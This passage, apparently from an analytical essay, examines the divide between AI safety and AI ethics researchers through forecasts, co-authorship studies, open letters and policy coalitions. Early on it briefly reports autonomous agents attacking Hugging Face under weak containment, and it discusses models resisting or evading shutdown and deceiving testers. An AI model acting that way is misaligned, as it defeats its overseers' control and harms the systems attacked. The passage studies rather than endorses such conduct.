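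In 2023 the median sceptic gave this event a 5% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. A "yes" would have surprised the sceptics much more, but it would not have won them over. The median sceptic expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% after a "yes" and 0.12% after a "no". The METR question is harder to satisfy. Breaking into a company's servers takes some of the relevant skills, but a "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that a model can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

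Rosenberg and colleagues had also foreseen that someone who expects dangerous AI would imagine an alarming version of an event such as a model resisting shutdown, while a sceptic would imagine one that only technically meets the definition. The real attack should have removed this problem by giving everyone the same event to discuss, but Alexander and the Breakthrough Journal writers still drew different conclusions from it, even though they largely agreed about its cause. This suggests that better-worded questions would not have resolved the disagreement.

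The joint article predicted that AI before strong AGI would work mostly as a tool, unable to operate autonomously for long periods. But by 2026 commercial agents were already working for long periods with little supervision, as were the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Either the forecast was too cautious, or the period of normal technology is ending before strong AGI arrives, a possibility the AI 2027 side had allowed for in a footnote. OpenAI's weak containment of the attacking agents also went against the article's advice to treat every system as possibly misaligned.

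An early success on benchmarks would not favour either side, because both had said it was possible. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that even a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because their view is about how slowly society absorbs new abilities. They did say that if AI begins to improve itself, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong. Their policy advice had not changed by May 2026.

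The AI 2027 authors had already reported in the joint article that they now expected strong AGI later, which brought them closer to their opponents. Between April and November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from 2028 to 2030, and his two co-authors' medians moved from 2031 to 2033 and 2035. They attributed the change to events since April and to improvements in their model.

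## Studies of who publishes with whom and on what

Publication records show whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together and whether they study the same problems. The records cover thousands of researchers, most of whom have never taken part in a structured exchange about AI risk. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller published what they call the first large-scale quantitative evidence of a schism between the two fields.

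### Sorting papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "power-seeking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "predictive policing", and kept the papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

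A paper counts as pure safety if all the keywords it matches are on the safety list, pure ethics if they are all on the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Of the papers, 44.6% are pure safety, 45.9% are pure ethics and 9.5% are mixed. Authors are classified the same way, based on all their papers together.

Keywords are a crude guide to what researchers believe. The safety list includes "out-of-distribution", a term for data unlike the data a system learned from, and the ethics list includes "hate speech" and "copyright". An engineer who improves how image classifiers handle blurry photographs can count as a safety researcher, and one who builds filters for abusive posts can count as an ethics researcher. Either may have no opinion about extinction or about which harms should come first.

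The keywords also picked up many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, their false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model to decide whether a paper belonged in the sample. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This check did not cover the division into safety and ethics, which still depended on the keywords.

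### Where the mixed authors went

Roytburg and Miller mapped collaboration by linking any two authors who had written a paper together, including only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the sample. They found that 83.1% of collaborations linked people of the same group, a measure called homophily, and they describe these collaborations as being between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

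Of the 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. Yet the published percentages show that the homophily figure doesn't treat mixed authors as a separate group. Suppose that of every 100 links, 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. Homophily, the share of links within a group, is then 83%. Of the 64 links that involve a safety author, 47 (73%) go to another safety author, and of the 53 that involve an ethics author, 36 (68%) go to another ethics author. Apart from rounding, these are the figures Roytburg and Miller report, and they leave no links to a third group. The same arithmetic fits all the other homophily figures they give.

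Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each one to a side. The word "exclusively" suggests that they left them out, but then homophily would have been 100%, because someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. Unless they labelled the network differently from how they describe, every link between the sides involves a mixed author whom they assigned to one side. Many of the links within a side probably involve mixed authors too. A researcher with three papers on robustness and two on racial bias would presumably count as a safety author, and a joint paper with a similar colleague would count as insular.

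Some of the homophily also comes from the method. Two people who write a paper together both get that paper's keywords, which makes their labels more likely to match. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides each paper's topic, and authors are assigned to the side with more of their papers. Two authors who share one paper will then be on the same side 62.5% of the time, even if no one avoids working with the other side. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the links at random. Both procedures remove this effect from the comparison, so they make 83.1% look more remarkable than it is.

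The 51% also calls for caution, because a single stray keyword is enough to count an author as mixed. If authors chose topics at random, about 59% of those with two papers would be mixed, and a higher share of those with more papers. So researchers do specialise, but about half of those who could have published in both vocabularies have done so.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily there was 71.2%, so about 29 of every 100 links join a safety paper to an ethics paper, compared with about 50 if people chose topics at random. This is the better measure of separation, because a paper's label doesn't depend on its links. However, it gives a lot of weight to prolific people, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links and someone with two papers creates one.

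### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers depends on a few individuals. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels and kept the network the same, the share was still 86.4%, so any two groups picked at random from this network would depend on its best-connected authors almost as much. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant, but it is too small to support a claim that the connection between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

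They call these connections extremely fragile because the share of chains that run through the top 1% of authors falls from 58% to zero when the 100 best-connected people are removed. The share also falls to zero when the labels are shuffled.

The evidence on distance is stronger. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so the two groups are farther apart than random groups would be. Figures in the appendix complicate this result.

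| Number of steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three steps, which is roughly a researcher's own circle, pairs of researchers from different sides are the least likely to be connected. Within five, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author, because safety researchers form a fairly dense network and ethics researchers a loose one. Within seven, the share of connected pairs from different sides is only one percentage point below the average for pairs from the same side, a gap that could be due to chance.

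Safety and ethics authors seem to write together less often than they would if they chose co-authors regardless of field. But half the regular authors in the network have used both vocabularies, so "schism" is too strong a word.

### Why people who agree may never write together

Most researchers find their co-authors among their supervisors, students and colleagues, or through a shared grant. Much of AI ethics draws on law, philosophy and sociology, while much of AI safety is computer science, and these departments are often in different buildings. People who work on machine translation probably don't write many papers with people who work on robot arms either, but that doesn't mean they disagree. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with two fields whose researchers have no dispute, so it is hard to say how unusual their figures are.

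Some of the separation comes from outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) imagine how a computer science student might enter it. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about the future of AI, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading papers on the forums on making those models safer. By then, nearly everyone the student might write with belongs to the same community, and the student may never have heard an argument from AI ethics, let alone rejected one.

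Funding strengthens these ties. Ahmed and colleagues mention the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded organisations and projects in this community until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. A funder that wants to prevent extinction will mostly support people who work on extinction, and those people will meet at its events. But the funder's choice also reflects a belief about what matters most. Co-authorship records look the same whether institutions separate people who agree or keep people apart because of what the institutions or their funders believe.

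Co-authorship patterns would look the same whether the two sides were hostile, indifferent or friendly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish several ways the fields deal with their differences. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side. In "disengagement", they avoid the subject. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they divide the labour, with one group handling fairness and the other alignment. None of these produces many joint papers. If both groups are content with the division of labour, they only appear to disagree.

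Joint papers don't prove agreement either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with three AI 2027 authors because the two groups disagreed, but a co-authorship network would show all five as close collaborators.

A sample of conference papers also leaves out many of the people most committed to either position. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where much safety research first appears, and could not include forum posts. On the other side, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing the study by Ahmed and colleagues and who argue that the power and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Critics who believe this have a reason to publish elsewhere. The most committed people on each side could therefore be further apart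 than the conference data suggest.

### Are the barriers social or intellectual?

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". They reason that the fields remain separate even though their themes overlap. Their conclusion is plausible, given how people find co-authors, but their study can't establish it. They did not measure anyone's beliefs or compare authors by department, employer or funder. Because co-authorship is a social relationship, a gap in co-authorship is a social gap whatever caused it.

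Roytburg and Miller describe several intellectual barriers between the two fields. Besides the distraction claim, they describe a "scoping argument" that safety-minded engineers might make against ethicists, that a call for justice or inclusivity is too vague to build into a system. They also say the two fields have almost entirely different standards of testing. Safety researchers attack a model to see how it fails, while ethicists audit its effects on people. Roytburg and Miller suggest that tensions over "risk, evidence, and moral priority" underlie the separation they measured. If so, the social gap results partly from intellectual disagreement.

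They propose joint conference tracks, mixed reviewer panels, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. These changes would offer a way to test whether institutions are the main obstacle. If they are, people who meet this way should keep collaborating when nobody requires it. If people write one paper and go back to their old partners, that would suggest that something other than a lack of opportunity had kept them apart, though habit and career incentives could also explain it.

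### Two different things called AI safety

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines what safety work is about. The researchers searched two academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following up references from 11 influential papers. They then read titles and abstracts, and finally full texts, and kept 383 papers after rejecting those that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

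The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when the training labels are wrong or the images are corrupted. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior" and included proofs about machines that rewrite their own code and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that "roughly two‑thirds" of papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, and "a very small fraction" are explicitly about extinction.

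The two-thirds figure does not exactly measure the share of papers about present systems, because a method can be concrete and still be meant for future machines, as with work on inferring human goals from human behaviour. Someone who fears a machine takeover might also study how to trick an image classifier, because it is the best available way to learn about unreliable machines. The search terms favoured ordinary engineering, since engineers called systems "robust" long before anyone spoke of AI safety, and the databases exclude most preprints and all forum discussions. The review does show that a large body of peer-reviewed work labelled as safety research would be useful to people who expect no catastrophe.

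Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, argue that people interested in existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways to do good) have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. They examined four places where this community forms and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives their ideas influence well beyond the forums.

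The two accounts seem to contradict each other largely because they use the name "AI safety" for different groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched databases by keyword, found engineers, and present AI safety as a continuation of aviation and nuclear safety. Ahmed and colleagues studied the members of a particular community and present AI safety as a movement concerned with the end of humanity. Both can be right about the people they studied, but they disagree about which group matters more for understanding the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that the focus on existential risk drives away researchers who don't share it, while Ahmed and colleagues think the community's growing influence is the reason to study it.

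Roytburg and Miller combine the two groups. They introduce AI safety through Nick Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and effective altruism, which is the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. But they also use keywords that match papers on jailbreaking and unfamiliar data, whose authors may have no connection with that community or with the future-focused position.

Ahmed and colleagues give a reason to doubt that anyone can rank social barriers above intellectual ones as causes of the separation. They describe building a community and producing knowledge as "mutually reinforcing". A forum brings together people who find an argument convincing, and those people produce forecasts and papers that make it more convincing to newcomers. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in depth, so they can't say whether ethicists form the same kind of community. Roytburg and Miller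 found that ethics authors form a loose network, which suggests that they may not.

Members of a community who share methods and values can also disagree. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts what would happen with AI, which research would reduce existential risk most, and what mistakes their community had made. The experts were more divided than outsiders tend to assume. If close colleagues can disagree about such questions, the distance between researchers in a network is a poor measure of how much their opinions differ.

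Redefining the field could remove part of the divide in name. *What Is AI Safety?* defends a simpler definition than those based on catastrophe or safety engineering, both of which it rejects: any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems is AI safety. Work on biased hiring software would then qualify, but the new label alone would not change the co-authors or priorities of the researchers doing it.

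### Transparency and interpretability

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared 3,550 papers and found that the titles and abstracts of AI safety and AI ethics papers had become more similar over the years, mainly because the wording of safety papers had moved closer to that of ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may be partly responsible, by making all papers sound alike. When one of the two researchers sorted the papers by problem and by method, many categories included papers from both fields.

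One example is how a system performs on data unlike its training data. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program trained on data from another hospital's patients. A safety researcher would typically ask how much accuracy falls, and an ethics researcher whether it falls more for some groups of patients than others. Both could use the same records and much of the same code.

The best-known problem the two fields share is that nobody can tell from the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network why it gave a particular answer. Ethicists usually discuss this under "transparency" or "explainability", and safety researchers increasingly under "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out what the internal parts of a network do. Both fields use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the answer, and counterfactual explanations, which show what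 change in the input would have changed the answer. Both also use autoencoders, which can separate a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. Ethicists use them to look for bias, and safety researchers use them to discover which concepts a network has learned.

The two groups' aims only partly overlap. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethicists mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, whereas safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, a useful explanation for the applicant might be that the software would have approved it if their income had been £3,000 higher. The applicant can act on this short explanation or challenge it. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its testers needs an accurate account of what happens inside the network, even if only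 ten specialists can read it.

Each aim can be met without the other. The statement about income could be true even if the software also used the applicant's postcode as a stand-in for race, which the applicant would never learn. A complete map of the network might reveal the postcode rule, but the applicant couldn't use the map unless somebody translated it. An auditor would want both the statement and the map, and some ethics researchers have begun to use mechanistic interpretability to find the sources of bias. Safety researchers have borrowed less from ethics. Ethicists often involve the people a system affects in its design or evaluation, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this approach almost completely absent from safety research.

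People can differ in these ways without holding opposite beliefs about AI. Someone could want both the applicant to get an answer and the deceptive model to get caught, and see these as separate jobs that need some of the same tools. But Roytburg and Miller put "explainability" on their safety list and "transparency" on their ethics list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals could be counted on either side of the supposed divide, depending on which word it used.

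## Open letters, policy positions and refusals to cooperate

Researchers who never write a paper together can sign the same open letter, and close colleagues can disagree about whether to sign it. What researchers do in public shows what they will support when opponents, employers and politicians are watching. But the audience also makes it hard to infer their views, because people sometimes sign texts they only half believe, or reject texts they mostly agree with, when they expect this to help their cause.

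### Three texts from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues write that the letter warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society", and that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce the risks of AI. Four of these critics, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Angelina McMillan-Major and the linguist Emily Bender, replied before the end of the month. They had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

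In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

| | Pause letter | "Stochastic Parrots" reply | Extinction statement |
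|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media, concentrated power | Human extinction |
| Cause | A race to build systems that nobody can understand or control | Companies' decisions in pursuit of profit | None given |
| Training of larger systems | Stop for at least six months | The aims and conduct of companies matter more than the pace | No demand |
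| AI-generated content | Watermarks and records of origin | The same | No demand |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products put out | No demand |
| Openness | Outside audits and certification | Disclosure of training data and model designs | No demand |

The pause letter and the reply have several demands in common, and a legislator could have combined the two lists in one bill. The four critics said they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking. The letter's signatories also wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, which is close to the critics' complaint about concentrated power.

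The texts conflict over what causes the harm. The signatories of the pause letter feared "digital minds" that might escape human control. The critics considered these minds imaginary and blamed the people and companies that build and sell the systems. A pause would have given researchers time to study systems that nobody understands, but it would have done little about how companies collect data and treat workers, because it would have stopped only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI could have gone on selling.

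The critics also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening. This was partly unfair, since propaganda and lost jobs are among the letter's first concerns. But the letter raises them as questions about what people should allow, whereas the reply describes workers and artists whom companies had already wronged.

The extinction statement contains much less to compare. It is so short that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it, and it did not commit the company heads who signed it to anything. When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, responded to the distraction claim by writing that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

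### Two halves of one field?

Some critics reject the idea that there is a divide to bridge. In a 2023 essay, Bender called talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical, because a schism splits something that used to be whole. In Bender's account, research on how automated systems harm people did not break away from a community that feared rogue machines. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that people use the term "artificial intelligence" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when no such set exists. If so, the two groups can hardly be halves of a single field that studies the dangers of AI.

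The history mostly supports Bender's account of the two fields' origins. The worry about superintelligent machines goes back to I. J. Good in the 1960s, while Crawford and Calo took their methods from law, sociology and anthropology. But groups with different origins can come to share a subject. Both groups now give evidence to the same legislators about the same companies, and about half of the regular authors Roytburg and Miller studied had used the vocabulary of both fields.

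Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more hostile historical argument. Their 2024 paper, outlined in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, traces the pursuit of AGI to seven interlocking ideologies that they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these involve the hope that technology will let humans, or whatever replaces them, far surpass humanity as it is. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live event with both, Gebru said she was mainly interested in "the eugenics angle", both in why people want AGI and in what they imagine it will do. They needed the acronym because explaining how each person, such as Nick Bostrom, was connected to several of the ideologies was unmanageable.

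The acronym encourages readers to attribute all seven ideologies to anyone who holds one of them. Many people who worry about losing control of AI hold none. For example, many of the machine-learning academics in Field's survey were concerned about catastrophe, though most had never learned the vocabulary of AI safety. The origins of an idea also cannot show that it is false. Whether people could keep control of a machine more capable than themselves does not depend on what the first people to ask that question thought about eugenics.

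Origins are more relevant to trust. A person who learns that an influential movement grew out of plans to improve the human species has reason to ask whom its utopia would include and who would decide. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can test whether AGI is safe, because engineers test a product against its purpose and AGI has no defined purpose. That argument doesn't depend on history. Globaia makes a similar point by comparing the builders' definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't specify what the system must never do.

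### Agents, responsibility and whether to build

The critics object to describing AI systems as if they were people. Gebru told The Markup that calling models intelligent anthropomorphizes them and lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". On this view, a headline saying an AI "escaped" leaves out the engineers who built it and the managers who approved the test.

Some of this disagreement is about words. "Agent" can mean software that chooses its own steps towards a goal, or a being with intentions that deserves blame. Someone can describe the systems that attacked Hugging Face as agents in the first sense without blaming them. The law already separates whether something acts on its own from who is responsible for what it does. In many countries, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for any injuries it causes, even if the keeper took every precaution. A future-focused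 researcher can likewise believe that a system will do things nobody ordered and that its maker should pay for them.

People still disagree about whether liability is enough, because they disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe is. If a hospital's software injures a patient, a court can order compensation, and that prospect makes companies more careful. No court could order compensation for an existential catastrophe. People who think such a catastrophe is possible will therefore want rules that apply before a system is built, in addition to liability, while those who think it is impossible may see such rules as a diversion from enforcing existing laws.

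People in both the near-term and long-term camps oppose building AGI. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want nobody to build superhuman AI, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two pairs object for nearly opposite reasons. Gebru and Torres see AGI as a badly specified product that companies sell with false promises, while Soares and Yudkowsky expect superhuman AI to be dangerously capable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has signed warnings about extinction but continues to build more capable models. On this question Soares is closer to Gebru than to Amodei, although most people would group Soares and Amodei together under AI safety.

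### Reasons for distrust

Gebru's distrust of AI companies comes partly from experience. According to TIME, she lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after refusing to remove her name from the paper on language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which does research outside the large companies.

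By 2026 the argument was mostly about law. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later, Gebru told Goodman (2026), in the interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that technology leaders were marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

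Other critics focus on what the warnings hide. *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (Tech Policy Lab, 2026) summarises a BBC article in which Bender said companies were drawing attention away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Duran (2026) introduces another interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the AI apocalypse story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

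People outside AI ethics make similar accusations. In Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, the investor Steve Eisman says that AI companies have nothing to protect them from competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Eisman and Gebru both accuse the companies of using fear to shape the law. If Gebru is right, companies will prefer promises that replace legal liability, but if Eisman is right, they will ask for binding rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The voluntary standards of September fit Gebru's account better, since they bind no rivals. If a company campaigned for a binding law that left liability intact and cost the largest developers the most, that would be evidence against both accounts.

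Arguments from motive also apply to people who dismiss the danger. The same article reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, oppose a broad slowdown. Both have obvious commercial reasons. Andrew Ng, who had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, now calls them "much more science fiction than science" and says they could distract from practical safety engineering. Ng is also warning about distraction, but from testing and cybersecurity, and he does not draw Gebru's conclusions about the industry.

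Future-focused researchers usually answer that the warnings are sincere. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, Prospect notes, and Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic before warning the public. People who leave are less likely to be advertising for their former employers. Swoboda and colleagues also observed that executives in other industries tend to play down the risks of their products. These replies are fairly convincing evidence that individuals are sincere, but they don't show that the warnings are correct, and a company can benefit from a sincere warning from a former employee. Prospect argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers are less different than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's "awesome power".

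Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist, rejects Coxon's forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that AI is already harmful and that many of its risks are real, but says that constant attention to the end of the world has made things worse. He nevertheless defended Coxon against people who had spread falsehoods about Coxon's career. He thought Coxon's account was useful evidence of what people inside the companies believe, though not of whether they are right.

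Some distrust concerns values more than motives. The blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* relays a statement by Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, about workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others whom AI systems already harm. Whittaker worries that acting only when a threat includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that earlier threats to everyone else didn't matter. This complaint is about which dangers lead governments to act, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and notes that extinction would kill those people too could still share it.

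### What the 2026 signatories agreed on

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed the largest recent statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back "an international effort" to create technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

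These employees made a more modest request than the 2023 letter's signatories, who wanted laboratories to stop training large models immediately. The employees asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, so people who think a slowdown is already overdue and people who hope never to need one can both sign.

Signatories give very different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google, known for research on the social harms of language models, writes that a mindless race gets in the way of technology that serves the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, considers American support essential to the liberties of the free world. Edward Hughes, chief scientist of the company Inherent, wants time to learn how large numbers of people use advanced AI together.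 John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and would like companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government gets involved.

Weidinger's and Hughes's comments would fit within AI ethics. But all the signatories work for AI companies, so they are not a sample of both camps. People who refuse on principle to work for such companies could not have signed. Only 76 of the 1,171 signatories, about 6%, left comments. The signatories included Amodei and chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta, which may have made signing easier for their staff. The list does not record how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

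### Agreeing without sharing reasons

Stix and Maas proposed that near-term and long-term researchers cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on what to do but not on the reasons. The idea comes from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it to explain how judges with different theories can reach the same decision. Two judges might both rule that a police search was illegal, one to protect privacy and the other to limit the power of the state, without settling which value is more fundamental. Stix and Maas add that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

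Stix and Maas give two conditions for using an incompletely theorized agreement. The underlying disagreement has to look intractable, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both sides need to address. Stix and Maas think AI policy meets both conditions, but acknowledge that others could contest this judgement.

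Stix and Maas draw their evidence that unity matters from three other technologies. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field. Popular science media had made the two positions look irreconcilable, and Stix and Maas think the community missed a chance to get politicians to take responsible development seriously. Something similar may be happening with AI. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo presented an essay by Soares and a sceptical one by Marx, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, as the two sides of the issue, a format with no obvious place for Marcus.

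The other two cases are successes. In 1975, biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California and set shared safety standards. Their openness helped start a wider public discussion. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed closely on concrete policy goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. They helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting these systems.

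These cases suggest that cooperation is worthwhile, but they are weak evidence for this kind of agreement. Stix and Maas claim only that division "may have contributed" to the trouble in nanotechnology. The missile scientists shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, so their agreement was probably more fully theorized than anything available in AI. The biologists at Asilomar were mostly discussing their own experiments, and did not have to decide whether to trust an industry far richer than they were.

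Stix and Maas suggest cooperation on norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse, on military AI, on disinformation, and on opaque systems that let authorities shape how people behave. Work on opaque systems would appeal both to critics of surveillance and to longtermists who fear that one generation could impose its values on all later ones. When they wrote, disagreement about superintelligence evidently hadn't stopped activists and lawyers with present-focused concerns from working on military AI in a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter.

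### Testing the idea

*Pacing the Frontier* meets the two conditions as its signatories see them. They consider the matter urgent, and they did not have to settle whether the main danger is an intelligence explosion, cyberattacks or a loss of liberty. But it also has two of the weaknesses that Stix and Maas warn about, vagueness and brittleness. A government could claim to have supported "an international effort" by paying for a conference or by negotiating a treaty with inspections. The agreement could also break down as soon as someone proposed using the tools, because Gao already wants a slowdown and other signatories may not. The statement also leaves out discrimination, working conditions and liability, so it gives the present-focused side little reason to sign.

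A better test of agreement between the camps came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified that the plan would leave workers and children exposed to harm while protecting the industry's worst companies. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year ban on state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Governors, state prosecutors and child-safety groups had also opposed it, so the researchers can't claim much of the credit.

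Here the question was urgent and concrete, and neither side had to accept the other's reasons. It was also an easy case, because blocking a law takes less agreement than writing one. Kak and Amodei could each hope that states would pass the laws they preferred, and Amodei wanted a national transparency standard, whose content would have raised new disputes. They also never had to sign the same document. AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology did lead to a joint article with fairly specific policies, but both groups were writing mainly about advanced AI.

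### A refusal

Some critics oppose cooperation with the AI safety movement even when they might want similar restrictions, because they see the movement as a swindle and an alliance with it as part of the problem. After the American elections of November 2026, Bender and Hanna said on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, that voters had rejected people who promote AI and the construction of data centres. They regretted that leading Democrats were responding by building closer ties with the technology industry and with "'AI safety' grifters".

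In their August essay *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) criticise people who admit the technology is harmful but defend "responsible" use of it. They call this middle ground untenable because it "requires carrying water for these clearly bad actors". They list habits they have noticed in its defenders, such as treating criticism of a product as an attack on its users, or accusing critics of hypocrisy because they fly or eat meat. Bender (2026) said in a post that the essay aimed to move readers towards "firm 'AI' resistance".

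They consider some technologies sold as AI useful, such as optical character recognition, which helps scholars and journalists by turning images of text into searchable text. They recommend judging each technology separately, so that people can defend character recognition without also having to defend chatbots. The essay's reasoning extends easily to safety researchers, though they are not its subject. If saying that AI companies are "not all bad" helps those companies, then signing a statement alongside their chief scientists probably does too.

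Stix and Maas's two conditions leave this problem out because they assume that both communities intend to contribute to responsible policy, which the critics doubt. Suppose a critic's signature would raise the chance of a good law from 50% to 55%, but would also make the industry more respectable and so raise the chance of a bad law later from 20% to 30%. If the two laws matter equally, the critic should refuse to sign, even while agreeing with the whole statement. A critic who trusted the companies more might estimate the second increase at one percentage point, and would then sign.

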